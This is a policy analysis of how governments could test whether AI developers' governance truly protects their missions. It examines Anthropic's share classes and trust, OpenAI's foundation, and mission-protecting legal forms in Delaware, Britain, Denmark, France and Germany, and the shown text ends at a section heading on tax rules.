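Any benefit for mission-driven developers needs an eligibility test to decide whether a developer's governance qualifies. The test has to apply to the company that trains and sells the AI systems. Otherwise a conventional developer could set up a charity beside the business, give it money to hand out but no votes in the company, and qualify through the charity. OpenAI's first reorganisation plan came close to this. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, cites the tax scholar Ellen Aprill, who thinks the earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little real control of the business.

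Seven criteria cover most of what matters: the company's stated purpose, who chooses its directors, which decisions need the mission guardian's consent, who can override the guardian, where profits may go, whether the guardian is independent and well informed, and who can enforce the arrangement. Developers need to provide documents as proof of each. A developer can satisfy each one on paper without changing how it makes decisions, so officials need to know how to recognize when this has happened.

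### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic is the most useful example because it had to describe its governance to investors before it could list its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
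| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders hold 50.1% of this vote, according to press reports and the registration statement. That figure measures voting power rather than ownership, and Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing it. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their special share follows the split among Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share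 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public shareholders would therefore gain real influence in such a disagreement.

Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside owners, have almost no votes because both hold Class N stock. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%. But Anthropic's suppliers also have influence through contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. An authority that looked only at shares would miss this influence.

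### The purpose clause

A company can prove its purpose with its certificate of incorporation, or charter, which Delaware companies file with the state. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This wording clearly rules out few, if any, product launches. A stronger clause would state whether purpose or profit takes priority when they conflict, or specify conduct that an outsider could check, such as independent testing before every major release.

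This is the easiest criterion to satisfy formally, since a developer can quickly copy a good clause from a competitor. Officials should also ask what vote could change the clause later. The wording still has some value as a backstop. According to KSL, Anthropic's directors would have to follow its public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the trust's share.

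### Who chooses the directors

A guardian needs the power to remove directors as well as appoint them, because a director nobody can dismiss has little reason to listen to it. The charter shows who has these powers, but shareholders can restrict their use through a voting agreement, in which they promise each other how they will vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force in early October, found signs that Anthropic's trust was party to such an agreement, which the company had not published.

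The trust elects four of the seven directors but has less control over one of those seats. When the trust nominates someone to this "designated" seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. She is also one of the founders, who elect the other three directors through a special share. If employees side with the founders, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven seats. Mowshowitz (2026) may have this in mind when he concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

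A guardian can also lose its majority when board seats are empty. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, even though the charter gave the trust a majority of the seats. The charter at the time also let the chief executive break ties. An eligibility test should count the directors in office rather than the seats in the charter, and set a deadline for filling vacancies.

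### Decisions that need the guardian's consent

Choosing directors gives a guardian general influence, but managers can release a dangerous system between board meetings. To qualify, a developer should therefore have to list decisions that require the guardian's consent. These might include releasing a model above a stated level of capability, handing over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), selling the company and changing its purpose clause. The list should be in the charter or another binding agreement, since managers can rewrite an internal policy.

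Anthropic's trust seems to have few such rights. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the company's filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, the pre-listing charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which is useful but does not itself let the trust block them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, which it could presumably do through the directors it elects. OpenAI's arrangement is more explicit, because a safety committee of its Foundation can halt a release.

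A developer that wants only the appearance of consent can give the guardian a veto over decisions that never come up, or define "release" so narrowly that a preview for selected customers does not count. The veto has little value if none of the company's major decisions in the past two years would have needed the guardian's consent, so officials can ask which ones would have.

### Who can override or abolish the guardian

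Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, along with large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Yet a large enough majority of stockholders had what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch" over the trust. This power, loops inferred, must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public. An authority that asked only for the charter would have given the trust full credit even though investors could remove it.

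The terms since the listing are clearer but depend on how long the founders stay. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. According to 凤凰网, the founders may also choose to give up control ten years after the listing. Once their control ends, the trust continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to abolish it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves.

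The 85% figure, unlike the 50.1% figure, comes from press accounts, so before relying on it an official should check the charter and the trust agreement to confirm the number and whether it means 85% of all shares or of votes cast. Because many small shareholders never vote, 85% of all shares might be almost impossible to reach, while 85% of votes cast might only be difficult.

A side agreement could undo the charter's commitments, so the authority can require developers to submit every document that affects the guardian's powers, along with a signed statement from the directors that no others exist. It could review commercially sensitive terms in confidence.

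### Limits on distributing profit

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders face neither an asset lock nor a cap on returns. The company has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into its own Public Benefit Fund, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their holding, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion. Gifts this large could do much good, but they do not limit what other shareholders can earn, so they do not change those shareholders' incentives.

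The charter and investment agreements show whether a developer limits the profits it pays out, but the limit can be so high that it never takes effect. A nonprofit can also pass profits to insiders through salaries or generous contracts with a supplier its directors own, so the authority needs accounts that show payments to insiders and related companies. For developers that depend on outside capital, the limit on payouts should carry less weight than control of the board, since investors have been more willing to give up votes than returns.

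### Independence, staff and information

Financial declarations can prove that trustees own no shares in the company, but not that they would stand up to the people who chose them. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, according to Stokel-Walker. Zinner reports that trustees now choose their successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, and can renew their one-year terms without limit. Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who proposed a federal charter for AI developers, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

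Even trustees of good character can do little if management controls all the information they receive. A guardian should have its own budget, the right to hire experts, and direct access to test results and the staff who produced them. Budgets and employment contracts can show that the guardian has its own experts. A dated log of its requests for information, with the company's replies, can show whether it gets what it requests. A promise of "regular briefings" is not enough, because management may decide what goes into them.

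In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter standard for claims of control over an AI developer. The developer should name the person responsible for the decision, give the date when the arrangement took effect and publish a number that outsiders can measure. It should also show that someone has used the power to stop a system or tested that power under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative number to publish.

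Officials could adapt this standard by requiring an annual drill in which the guardian orders engineers to halt a mock release and an observer records whether they comply. The drill would show whether the guardian knows whom to call, but with no money at stake, it would reveal little about how people would behave under pressure.

### Who can enforce the arrangement

Someone outside the board needs both the right and a reason to sue if directors ignore the mission. An attorney general can act against a charity's board. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance interests, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

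Listing therefore made Anthropic easier to sue. At the offer price, about 24,000 shares would be enough to bring a suit, and a campaigning charity could buy that many. It would probably still lose, because Delaware law gives directors who balance these interests protection similar to the business judgment rule.

The statute and the guardian's founding agreement show who has the right to sue. A developer that meets this criterion only on paper usually does so by giving that right to people who would never use it, such as shareholders who profit from a breach.

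### Four developers compared

The table below scores four cases from 0 (no protection) to 2 (strong protection) on each criterion. The charity laboratory is a generic example with no shareholders, similar to LawZero. The PBC is a hypothetical company with a precisely worded purpose clause, ordinary shareholders and no guardian.

| Criterion | Charity laboratory | OpenAI | Anthropic | PBC with no other safeguard |
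|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | 2: specific and exclusive | 1: broad, though the mission comes first on safety | 1: broad | 2: specific |
| Choice of directors | 2: no investor has a vote | 2: Foundation appoints and removes all | 1: trust elects four of seven, one conditionally | 0: shareholders elect all |
| Consent to decisions | 2: charity's board decides | 2: Foundation committee can halt a release | 1: trust has notice of some actions and influence through directors | 0: none |
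| Override | 2: no owners who could abolish the board | 1: Foundation could agree to give up control | 1: founders with employees, or later 85% of shareholders | 0: shareholders can replace the board |
| Profit limits | 2: full ban | 1: no cap, but a charity held 26% at the reorganisation | 0: no cap | 0: no cap |
| Independence, staff and information | 1: no investors, but no separate overseer | 1: expert committee, but overlapping boards | 1: trustees own no shares, but their resources are unproven | 0: no guardian |
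| Enforcement | 2: attorney general | 2: two attorneys general, under an agreement | 1: shareholders | 1: shareholders |
| **Total out of 14** | **13** | **10** | **6** | **3** |
| **Control only (directors, consent, override), out of 6** | **6** | **5** | **3** | **0** |

The PBC would tie with the charity and beat both OpenAI and Anthropic if the purpose clause were the only criterion, but it would score zero if the only criterion were control of the company. With the other six criteria weighted equally, the PBC overtakes Anthropic only if the purpose clause counts at least five times as much as each of them, and overtakes OpenAI at nine times. No legislator would openly choose such weights, yet a law that offers a benefit to "any nonprofit or public benefit corporation" is more extreme, because it gives control no weight at all.

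How OpenAI and Anthropic rank against each other depends more on judgement. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that, with OpenAI's two boards overlapping, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board. An authority that disqualified developers with overlapping boards would reject OpenAI and might accept Anthropic, despite the four-point gap between them in the table.

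Adding up scores also lets a developer make up for a fatal defect with strengths elsewhere. A trust that elects every director is of little use if shareholders can abolish it at any time. A safer rule would require at least 1 point each for choice of directors, override, independence and enforcement, and would use the total only to set the size of the benefit. On the scores above, the PBC would fail and the other three would pass.

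Even a careful test of a developer's documents is weak evidence of how well its guardian would hold up in a crisis. OpenAI would probably have scored higher in October 2023, when its cap on returns was still in force, than it would now. Yet a month later, under pressure from staff and investors, its board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive days after firing him.

### A statute, a regulator or a private certifier

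A fixed statutory definition gives developers and investors the most certainty, because they can arrange the company to fit it and raise money on the assumption that the benefit will last. It also leaves officials little room to favour their friends. But lawyers can design a structure that meets the wording and defeats the purpose, and the definition soon becomes outdated. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time. A definition that legislators had modelled on the company a month earlier would not have covered the founders' special share.

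A regulator with discretion can look beyond a developer's governance documents. It can ask why a trust has no staff, or refuse an arrangement whose only evident purpose is to obtain the benefit. Britain's regulator of community interest companies, a legal form for social enterprises, already makes this kind of judgement when it considers whether a reasonable person would think a company's activities benefit the community. But discretion makes decisions harder to predict, and a founder may give up control of a company only to be refused support. Binding advance rulings would help with this. A government could also use its discretion to reward developers that cooperate with it on unrelated matters. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help guard against that.

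Private certifiers can work across borders and may know more about corporate governance than a small agency. The best-known precedent is B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies as "B Corps" for their social and environmental conduct. B Lab requires directors to consider people other than shareholders but does not require a guardian with votes, so its certificate would not settle the questions on which the four cases above differ. Companies can also give up certification when the conditions become inconvenient. Etsy, the online marketplace, let its certification lapse in 2017 rather than change its legal form.

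There are so few leading AI developers that a private certifier might have only half a dozen customers, and failing one could lose it a large share of its income. Governments could reduce this pressure by paying the certifier from a common fund and rechecking some of its work. American hospitals, for example, can qualify for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, through private accreditation, and government inspectors re-examine a sample of them.

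Existing law also shows how to combine a fixed rule with judgement. An American charity can qualify as publicly supported, and so avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, if it gets at least a third of its support from the public over five years. A charity that gets less than a third but at least 10% can still qualify if its broader circumstances show that it depends on the public. Most applicants get a quick answer, and officials spend their time on the doubtful cases.

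The same approach would suit AI developers. A statute could set the minimum requirements for choosing directors, for overriding the guardian and for enforcement, since a regulator can largely check those from documents. The regulator would also judge independence and access to information, and could reject arrangements that exist only to pass the test. Larger benefits give developers more to gain by gaming the rules, which strengthens the case for discretion. A fixed definition is enough for a small benefit, such as a lower filing fee.

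### Rechecking and withdrawing the qualification

A developer's structure can change between annual reviews. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special shares. Anthropic filed its registration statement in October, with a warning that the contents were incomplete and might change. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, and its shares were trading on 19 November. An authority should assess the final documents and reassess them whenever the developer changes its charter, share classes or trust agreement.

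A stock market listing, a very large investment, a guardian's seat that stays empty for more than about 90 days, or any use of a power to override the guardian should also trigger a review. One foreseeable change is at Anthropic, where the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms when the founders' share lapses, according to KSL. This would slow a hostile takeover, but it could also slow a guardian that wanted new directors, unless the guardian kept its power to remove them. Between such events, a short annual declaration and a full review every three to five years would probably be enough.

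Withdrawal of support should depend on what went wrong. A developer with a late filing or an unfilled seat should have a few months to fix the problem. One that strips its guardian of power should lose the benefit at once and repay part of what it received. Otherwise, it could collect the benefit for years and drop the structure just before a profitable sale. Some withdrawals can be automatic. American charities, for example, lose their federal tax exemption if they fail to file a required annual return for three years in a row.

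The threat of losing qualification would deter investors from overriding a guardian, since their shares would lose value. But a developer that has permanently lost its qualification has less reason to keep its remaining safeguards, so the authority should allow developers to requalify. The authority should count it against a company if it refuses to show the guardian its test results, but not merely because the guardian has never blocked anything.

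## Creating legal forms that protect a mission

A legislature can help more developers pass an eligibility test by creating a legal form with the protections built in, so that founders do not have to invent their own. Delaware, Britain, Denmark and France have done this, and Germany is designing a form. Delaware and France mainly give directors permission to pursue a mission. Britain restricts where a company's money can go, as Germany's form would, while Denmark lets a foundation hold control permanently. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars from investors could easily use some of these forms but would find others almost unusable.

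### Delaware's public benefit corporation

A company becomes a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Almost any lawful business could name such a benefit. The statute does not rank this benefit against the other interests that directors must balance.

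The statute protects directors well. A decision about the balance satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no personal stake, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the benefit, because directors owe them no duty to pursue it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike a balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Delaware charters commonly exempt directors from damages for breaches that involve neither disloyalty nor bad faith, so a shareholder who won a suit over the mission could usually expect a court order but no damages.

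Shareholders must own at least 2% of a company to bring such a suit. The requirement is capped at $2 million of shares in a listed company, but private companies have no cap, so it is a real obstacle at a private AI developer. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation, 2% came to about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each hold more than that, but the Foundation can already replace the directors, and Microsoft has little reason to sue for more caution. Smaller shareholders can pool their shares to reach the threshold.

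At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement of its objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Under the original 2013 law, holders of 90% of the shares had to agree before an ordinary company could become a PBC, and holders of two-thirds had to agree before a PBC could stop being one. Delaware cut the entry vote to two-thirds in 2015. In July 2020 it lowered both thresholds to a majority of the outstanding shares, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2020) reported. Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit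 Corporations* (2020) reports that the amendments also ended a special appraisal right, which had let shareholders who objected to a change of status demand the fair value of their shares in cash.

A charter can still require a larger majority to give up PBC status. Without that requirement, the main obstacle is that a Delaware board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it. A company can therefore drop PBC status as soon as its directors and a bare majority of shareholders agree, though a guardian that appoints the board can prevent this. The statute also bars nonprofit corporations from merging with PBCs, so a Delaware charity such as the OpenAI Foundation cannot abandon its mission by merging into the business it controls.

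Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to do so soon, according to the law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, and many more are private. Only a handful were listed when Delaware relaxed its voting requirements for conversion in 2020. The change may have contributed to the increase, but companies founded as PBCs never needed a conversion vote, and there have been two booms in share offerings since then.

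### The first court ruling on the form

Weiss wrote that no suit against a Delaware PBC for neglecting its mission had ever been reported, and none is known since. The state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, decided its first case on PBCs, a dispute about money, only in July 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

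MPower Financing lends to international students in North America. In January 2025 it was about to breach a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two investment funds, which already held about $109 million of its debt and a quarter of its shares, offered emergency finance on condition that they could turn the debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round four years earlier. They would then own nearly 85% of the company. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

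Some of the shareholders sued. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, dismissed the case. Directors of ordinary Delaware companies must seek the best available price when they sell control. He concluded that PBC directors do not have this duty, because it would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether courts might still ask if the directors acted reasonably. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent, and they had alleged no facts to show that it was uninformed about any of the interests it had to balance, apart from the shareholders' own.

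This lets an AI developer's board, unlike an ordinary company's, accept the lower of two bids if it comes from the company more likely to test the developer's systems properly. It also shows how hard a suit over the mission would be to win. The shareholders argued too late that the committee had not balanced anything, and Cook faulted them for not using their right to inspect the company's records. A future plaintiff could start with those records, but minutes showing that the board discussed safety for an hour would probably satisfy the court, whatever the board then decided.

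The form also did not prevent a change in control of MPower. Under the deal, the funds could appoint seven directors and veto new shares, mergers and the hiring of managers. The funds may serve students well, but a mission-driven company that runs short of cash can end up under the control of its lenders, and the PBC statute gives no one outside the company a say.

### Britain's community interest company

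Britain created the community interest company (CIC) through a 2004 Act, mainly for social enterprises. Founders get a recognised label and a cheap, standard set of rules, but no tax relief. More than 30,000 companies use the form. Most are small, and most have no shareholders.

The asset lock is the central protection. A CIC may transfer assets for less than their market value only to another asset-locked body or for the benefit of the community. It can pay any shareholders no more than 35% of its distributable profits in total, and if it closes they recover only what they paid in for their shares. Performance-related interest on its loans is also capped. In 2014 Britain abolished a separate limit on dividends per share because it discouraged investors.

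A dedicated regulator decides which companies qualify as CICs and receives an annual report from each. The regulator can investigate a CIC, remove its directors, appoint a manager or sue in the company's name. In practice, the office is small and intervenes mostly after complaints. A CIC cannot become an ordinary company. It can only dissolve or convert into a charity or a community benefit society, a kind of cooperative with a similar lock.

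A CIC's asset lock preserves the value of its assets but does not stop it from selling them. A CIC that had trained a powerful AI system could sell it to a conventional developer at the full market price, and only the proceeds would stay locked. This hardly matters for a village shop, since the community gets the money. But if a developer's mission is to control how others use a dangerous technology, a sale at a fair price could defeat that mission. A legal form for AI developers would therefore also need to give a guardian a veto over such sales.

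### Denmark's commercial foundations

A Danish founder can give a business, or a controlling stake in one, to a commercial foundation. Neither the founder nor the founder's heirs can take the gift back. About 1,300 such foundations exist, including the one that controls Novo Nordisk. Foundation-owned companies have generally performed at least as well as others.

Denmark rewrote the law on these foundations in 2014. It requires starting capital of at least 300,000 kroner, or about $45,000. The founder and close relatives may not form a majority of the board unless the Danish Business Authority agrees. The authority must also consent before a foundation changes its purpose, dissolves, or takes any drastic step that might leave it unable to follow its charter. It can remove board members who neglect their duties. A separate governance code recommends that foundation directors not sit on the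 board of the operating company, and foundations must explain any departure from it. Under such a code, OpenAI would have to explain why its foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The law locks in the foundation's control of the operating company, which can still be an ordinary listed business that pays dividends of any size to outside shareholders. At Novo Nordisk, the foundation holds about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes, because its shares carry ten times as many votes as those on the stock exchange.

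Danish officials enforce whatever purpose the founder wrote into the foundation's charter. A foundation whose chartered purpose is to keep the company strong will not hold back a profitable AI product, and officials would have no reason to object. A founder who wants restraint has to write it into the charter at the start.

### France's mission-led company

France introduced the *société à mission* in 2019. A company writes a purpose and social and environmental objectives into its articles and appoints a mission committee, separate from the board, that includes at least one employee. Companies with fewer than 50 employees can appoint a single person instead. An accredited outside body checks whether the company is meeting its objectives, usually every two years. About 2,000 companies have adopted the status.

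This is closer supervision of the mission than Delaware provides. The committee can demand the documents it needs and reports to shareholders every year. If the outside body finds that the company is not pursuing its objectives, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to strip it of the status, which is the only special penalty. But the committee cannot block a decision or dismiss a director, and in a typical large company two-thirds of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting can remove the mission from the articles.

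The food group Danone became the first large listed company with this status in June 2020, after more than 99% of the votes cast supported the change. In March 2021 its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chair and chief executive who had championed the mission, under pressure from investors who disliked the company's results. Danone kept its status, but the episode shows that the form does not protect the people responsible for carrying out the mission. It does not prove that the investors opposed the mission, because they had real complaints about the business.

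### Germany's proposed company with locked assets

In their coalition agreement, Germany's governing parties promised a new legal form, the *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (company with tied assets). The justice ministry published a framework for it on 4 March 2026, after more than six years of public debate, according to Verfassungsblog's *Konzept und Rahmen* (2026). In November, a business succession adviser's press release, *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmensnachfolge* (2026), still described the form as planned, and no company can use it yet.

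BMJV's *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), a framework written jointly by the justice and finance ministries, contains the strictest asset lock of the five. The company could never distribute profits. It could not offer executive bonuses tied to results, or loans whose interest depends on profit. Members would normally have one vote each, could not sell their membership, and on leaving would get back at most what they had put in. If the company closed, its remaining assets would go to another company of the same kind or to the state.

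No vote could remove the lock. The company could not convert into another German legal form, and the ministries want to let it move to another EU country only if it adopts a form with a comparable lock. Auditing associations that already inspect cooperatives would check compliance every one or two years. In its *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026), the German lawyers' association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) objects that there are few such associations, most specialise in sectors such as banking, and they may advise the companies they audit.

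The asset lock does not by itself give the company a mission. The ministries are still considering whether to require a sustainable or public purpose, and the Greens, who support the form, oppose requiring one. A developer could therefore lock up its profits and still race to release its next model. The ministries are also considering letting founders make other terms permanent, such as the company's line of business or a ban on selling it. For AI, these terms could be more useful than the asset lock.

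The table compares the five forms.

| Form | What is locked | Who enforces it | How a company leaves | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware PBC | Nothing; directors must balance interests | Shareholders above a threshold | Board proposal and a majority of shares | Nearly two dozen listed or about to list; many more private |
| British CIC | Assets, and 65% of distributable profits | Dedicated regulator | Only by dissolving or becoming a charity or community benefit society | More than 30,000 |
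| Danish commercial foundation | Foundation's assets and purpose, and through them control | Danish Business Authority | Only with the authority's consent | About 1,300 |
| French *société à mission* | Nothing; the company must pursue stated objectives | Mission committee, outside verifier, courts | Usually two-thirds of votes cast | About 2,000 |
| German proposal | All profits and assets | Cooperative auditing associations | Not possible within Germany | None yet |

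### How a developer could raise $40 billion in each form

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion wants to raise $40 billion by selling new shares. As a Delaware PBC or a *société à mission*, it would sell about 9% of the enlarged company, just as an ordinary company would. The law would not limit the new investors' returns, and they would get votes unless the charter withheld them. Each such sale slightly weakens the control held by the mission's supporters, unless a guardian holds control separately.

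The British form would make the same sale far more expensive. If a share is worth the profits its owner can ever receive, limiting distributions to 35% of profits cuts the value of the shares to about 35% of what it would otherwise be. After the sale, the shares of the $440 billion company would be worth $154 billion, so the new investors would need 26% of them to receive shares worth what they paid.

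Existing shareholders would also have less reason to approve the sale, because 65% of whatever the new money earned would stay locked. A $40 billion project would have to be worth about $114 billion before it left them better off. Legislators who think AI companies invest too fast might welcome this, but it would not suit a developer with conventional rivals. Venture capital firms that count on selling their shares for many times what they paid would mostly stay away.

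Under the Danish arrangement, a foundation that began with the whole company could sell the 9% stake as shares with one vote each and keep shares with ten votes each, leaving the new investors with only about 1% of the votes. The foundation would keep a majority of the votes even if it sold all but a little more than 9% of the shares. A founder can give the foundation this control before outsiders invest, but a developer that already has investors must persuade them to give up votes they have paid for.

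The German framework would rule out the sale, leaving the developer with only retained profits, members' own contributions and ordinary loans. At 8%, a $40 billion loan would cost $3.2 billion a year in interest, whether or not the company made a profit. Anthropic ran at an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, so even a leading developer could hardly have paid this from its earnings. Lenders would also want more security than usual, because they could neither take shares as collateral nor swap their debt for shares in a crisis, as the Deutscher Anwaltverein points out. MPower's lenders negotiated the right to make that swap. The German rules would have kept them from taking over the company, but it might have gone bankrupt instead.

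Two rival versions of the German form would be less restrictive. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (Sanders, Neitzel and colleagues, 2024), which law professors wrote at the request of three members of parliament, would let investors hold non-voting shares that pay a profit, according to the lawyers' association. *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary motion from the Greens, calls for allowing loans and similar instruments that pay investors more when the company does well. Investors do buy claims without votes, and Amazon and Google hold almost voteless stock in Anthropic. But that stock gains value without limit as the company grows, which a profit-linked loan may not do.

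### Whether contracts can do the same work

Weiss thinks ordinary companies can already achieve most of this. Start-ups have long used their charters to give investors vetoes over matters such as dividends, and a company could give a guardian a veto over risky releases in the same way. A recent addition to Delaware law, section 122(18), also lets a company agree by contract not to take certain actions without a shareholder's consent, and a guardian would need only one share to qualify. Some scholars believe directors could sign away nearly all their powers under this provision.

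Directors who fear a lawsuit from investors can ask the investors to promise in advance not to sue. Courts will uphold such a promise only if it is reasonable and covers a specific transaction, and it cannot excuse an intentional breach of duty. Weiss thinks few directors need this protection, because venture capital firms are afraid of losing the next deal and so rarely sue founders.

German professional bodies make a similar case. The Bundessteuerberaterkammer, the federal chamber of tax advisers, sees no need for a new legal form when existing law can achieve the same aims, according to its *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). The Deutscher Anwaltverein, a lawyers' association, says an ordinary limited company can require unanimity to change its rules on profits, or give a foundation a veto over such changes. The foundation usually gets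 this veto through a golden share, which lets its holder veto named decisions or make certain appointments, whatever the share's economic value. The association says only a permanent lock is impossible under current law.

Beck and colleagues reply that golden shares held by foundations are expensive, bureaucratic and legally uncertain, which makes them practical mainly for large companies. They report that more than 1,000 companies called for the new form in 2024. In an older survey of 417 medium-sized family firms, 42% could imagine using such a form. That suggests real demand, though owners who can imagine giving up the right to their profits may not do it. Most of these firms also want to find a successor when no child wants the business, a problem that AI developers do not have.

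Cost is a good reason to offer small companies a standard legal form. Weiss notes that venture capital firms look at dozens of companies for every one they fund, and may pass over a start-up whose structure takes too long to understand. A form that investors already know would make that less likely. It would make little difference to a developer that raises $81 billion on the stock exchange and can easily afford lawyers.

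For the largest developers, the better argument for a statutory form is that it would be harder to undo than a contract. The parties to a contract can agree to change it, and the parties to a developer's charter are mostly people who would profit from a change. Anthropic's founders built their trust by private agreement, and investors obtained a way to override it. A statute could forbid that kind of override, and the founders could then truthfully tell investors that the law left no room to negotiate one. A statute can also give a regulator or an attorney general the right to object, which a private contract cannot do. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company because of two attorneys general.

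Weiss acknowledges that contracts are also open to legal challenge. The directors of an ordinary company owe duties to its shareholders even after they have signed away a veto. Investors could argue that the agreement was a breach of duty, or that directors should break it when keeping it becomes too costly. Weiss expects such challenges to fail but knew of no ruling on the point. Directors of a PBC would have a better defence, because the statute already requires them to weigh the public benefit. The PBC form is therefore most useful when combined with a private agreement with a guardian, which is how Anthropic and OpenAI both use it.

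### Choices for a legislature

None of the five forms suits a leading AI developer as it stands, but a legislature could combine parts of them. The Danish separation of votes from profits lets a company raise money without giving up control. Delaware's balancing duty protects directors who follow the guardian's wishes. The French requirement for an outside check would help a guardian see whether managers keep their promises. Fan and Nguyen would amend company law to require AI start-ups to have a board committee on safety. A legislature could instead require the committee only at companies that choose the new form.

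Adopting these legal forms should be optional, since the evidence for them is too thin to justify requiring them. How hard it should be to leave them is a more difficult question. The Deutscher Anwaltverein calls a permanent lock the "dictate of the dead hand" over later generations and warns that no founder can foresee what a company will need decades ahead. This argument is especially strong for AI, where a safety rule that made sense in 2020 may look absurd in 2026. But a lock that shareholders can remove does little to protect the mission, because they will most want to remove it when the mission starts to cost them money.

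Denmark has a workable compromise: a public authority must approve any change to the purpose. An AI statute could require the consent of both the guardian and the authority, and allow a change only if the company showed that the old terms no longer served the mission. A lack of money alone would not be enough, because otherwise every funding round would be a reason to apply. A legislature worried about permanence could let the lock expire after, say, 20 years unless the guardian renewed it.

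Supervision costs money, so a legal form that few organizations use needs an existing body to supervise it. In an American state, the attorney general's charity office is the obvious candidate, although it would need technical help. Relying on shareholders to enforce the mission is cheaper, but Delaware's experience suggests that they will rarely do so.

A lock must also cover moves to another jurisdiction. American companies can reincorporate in a different state without moving their offices or staff, so a developer could leave Delaware for a state with no such lock and then drop its mission. The statute should require the same consent for reincorporation, a merger or the sale of the company's main AI systems as it does for a change of purpose.

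## Tax rules on charities that own AI companies

Section 4943 of the federal tax code is the main tax obstacle to foundation ownership of companies in the United States, and only Congress can change it. When an American gives a company to a private foundation, the foundation usually has five years to sell all but a minority of the voting shares. If it does not, it faces a tax of up to twice the value of the shares it should have sold. In Denmark, by contrast, a founder can give a foundation permanent control of a company.

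### Public charities and private foundations

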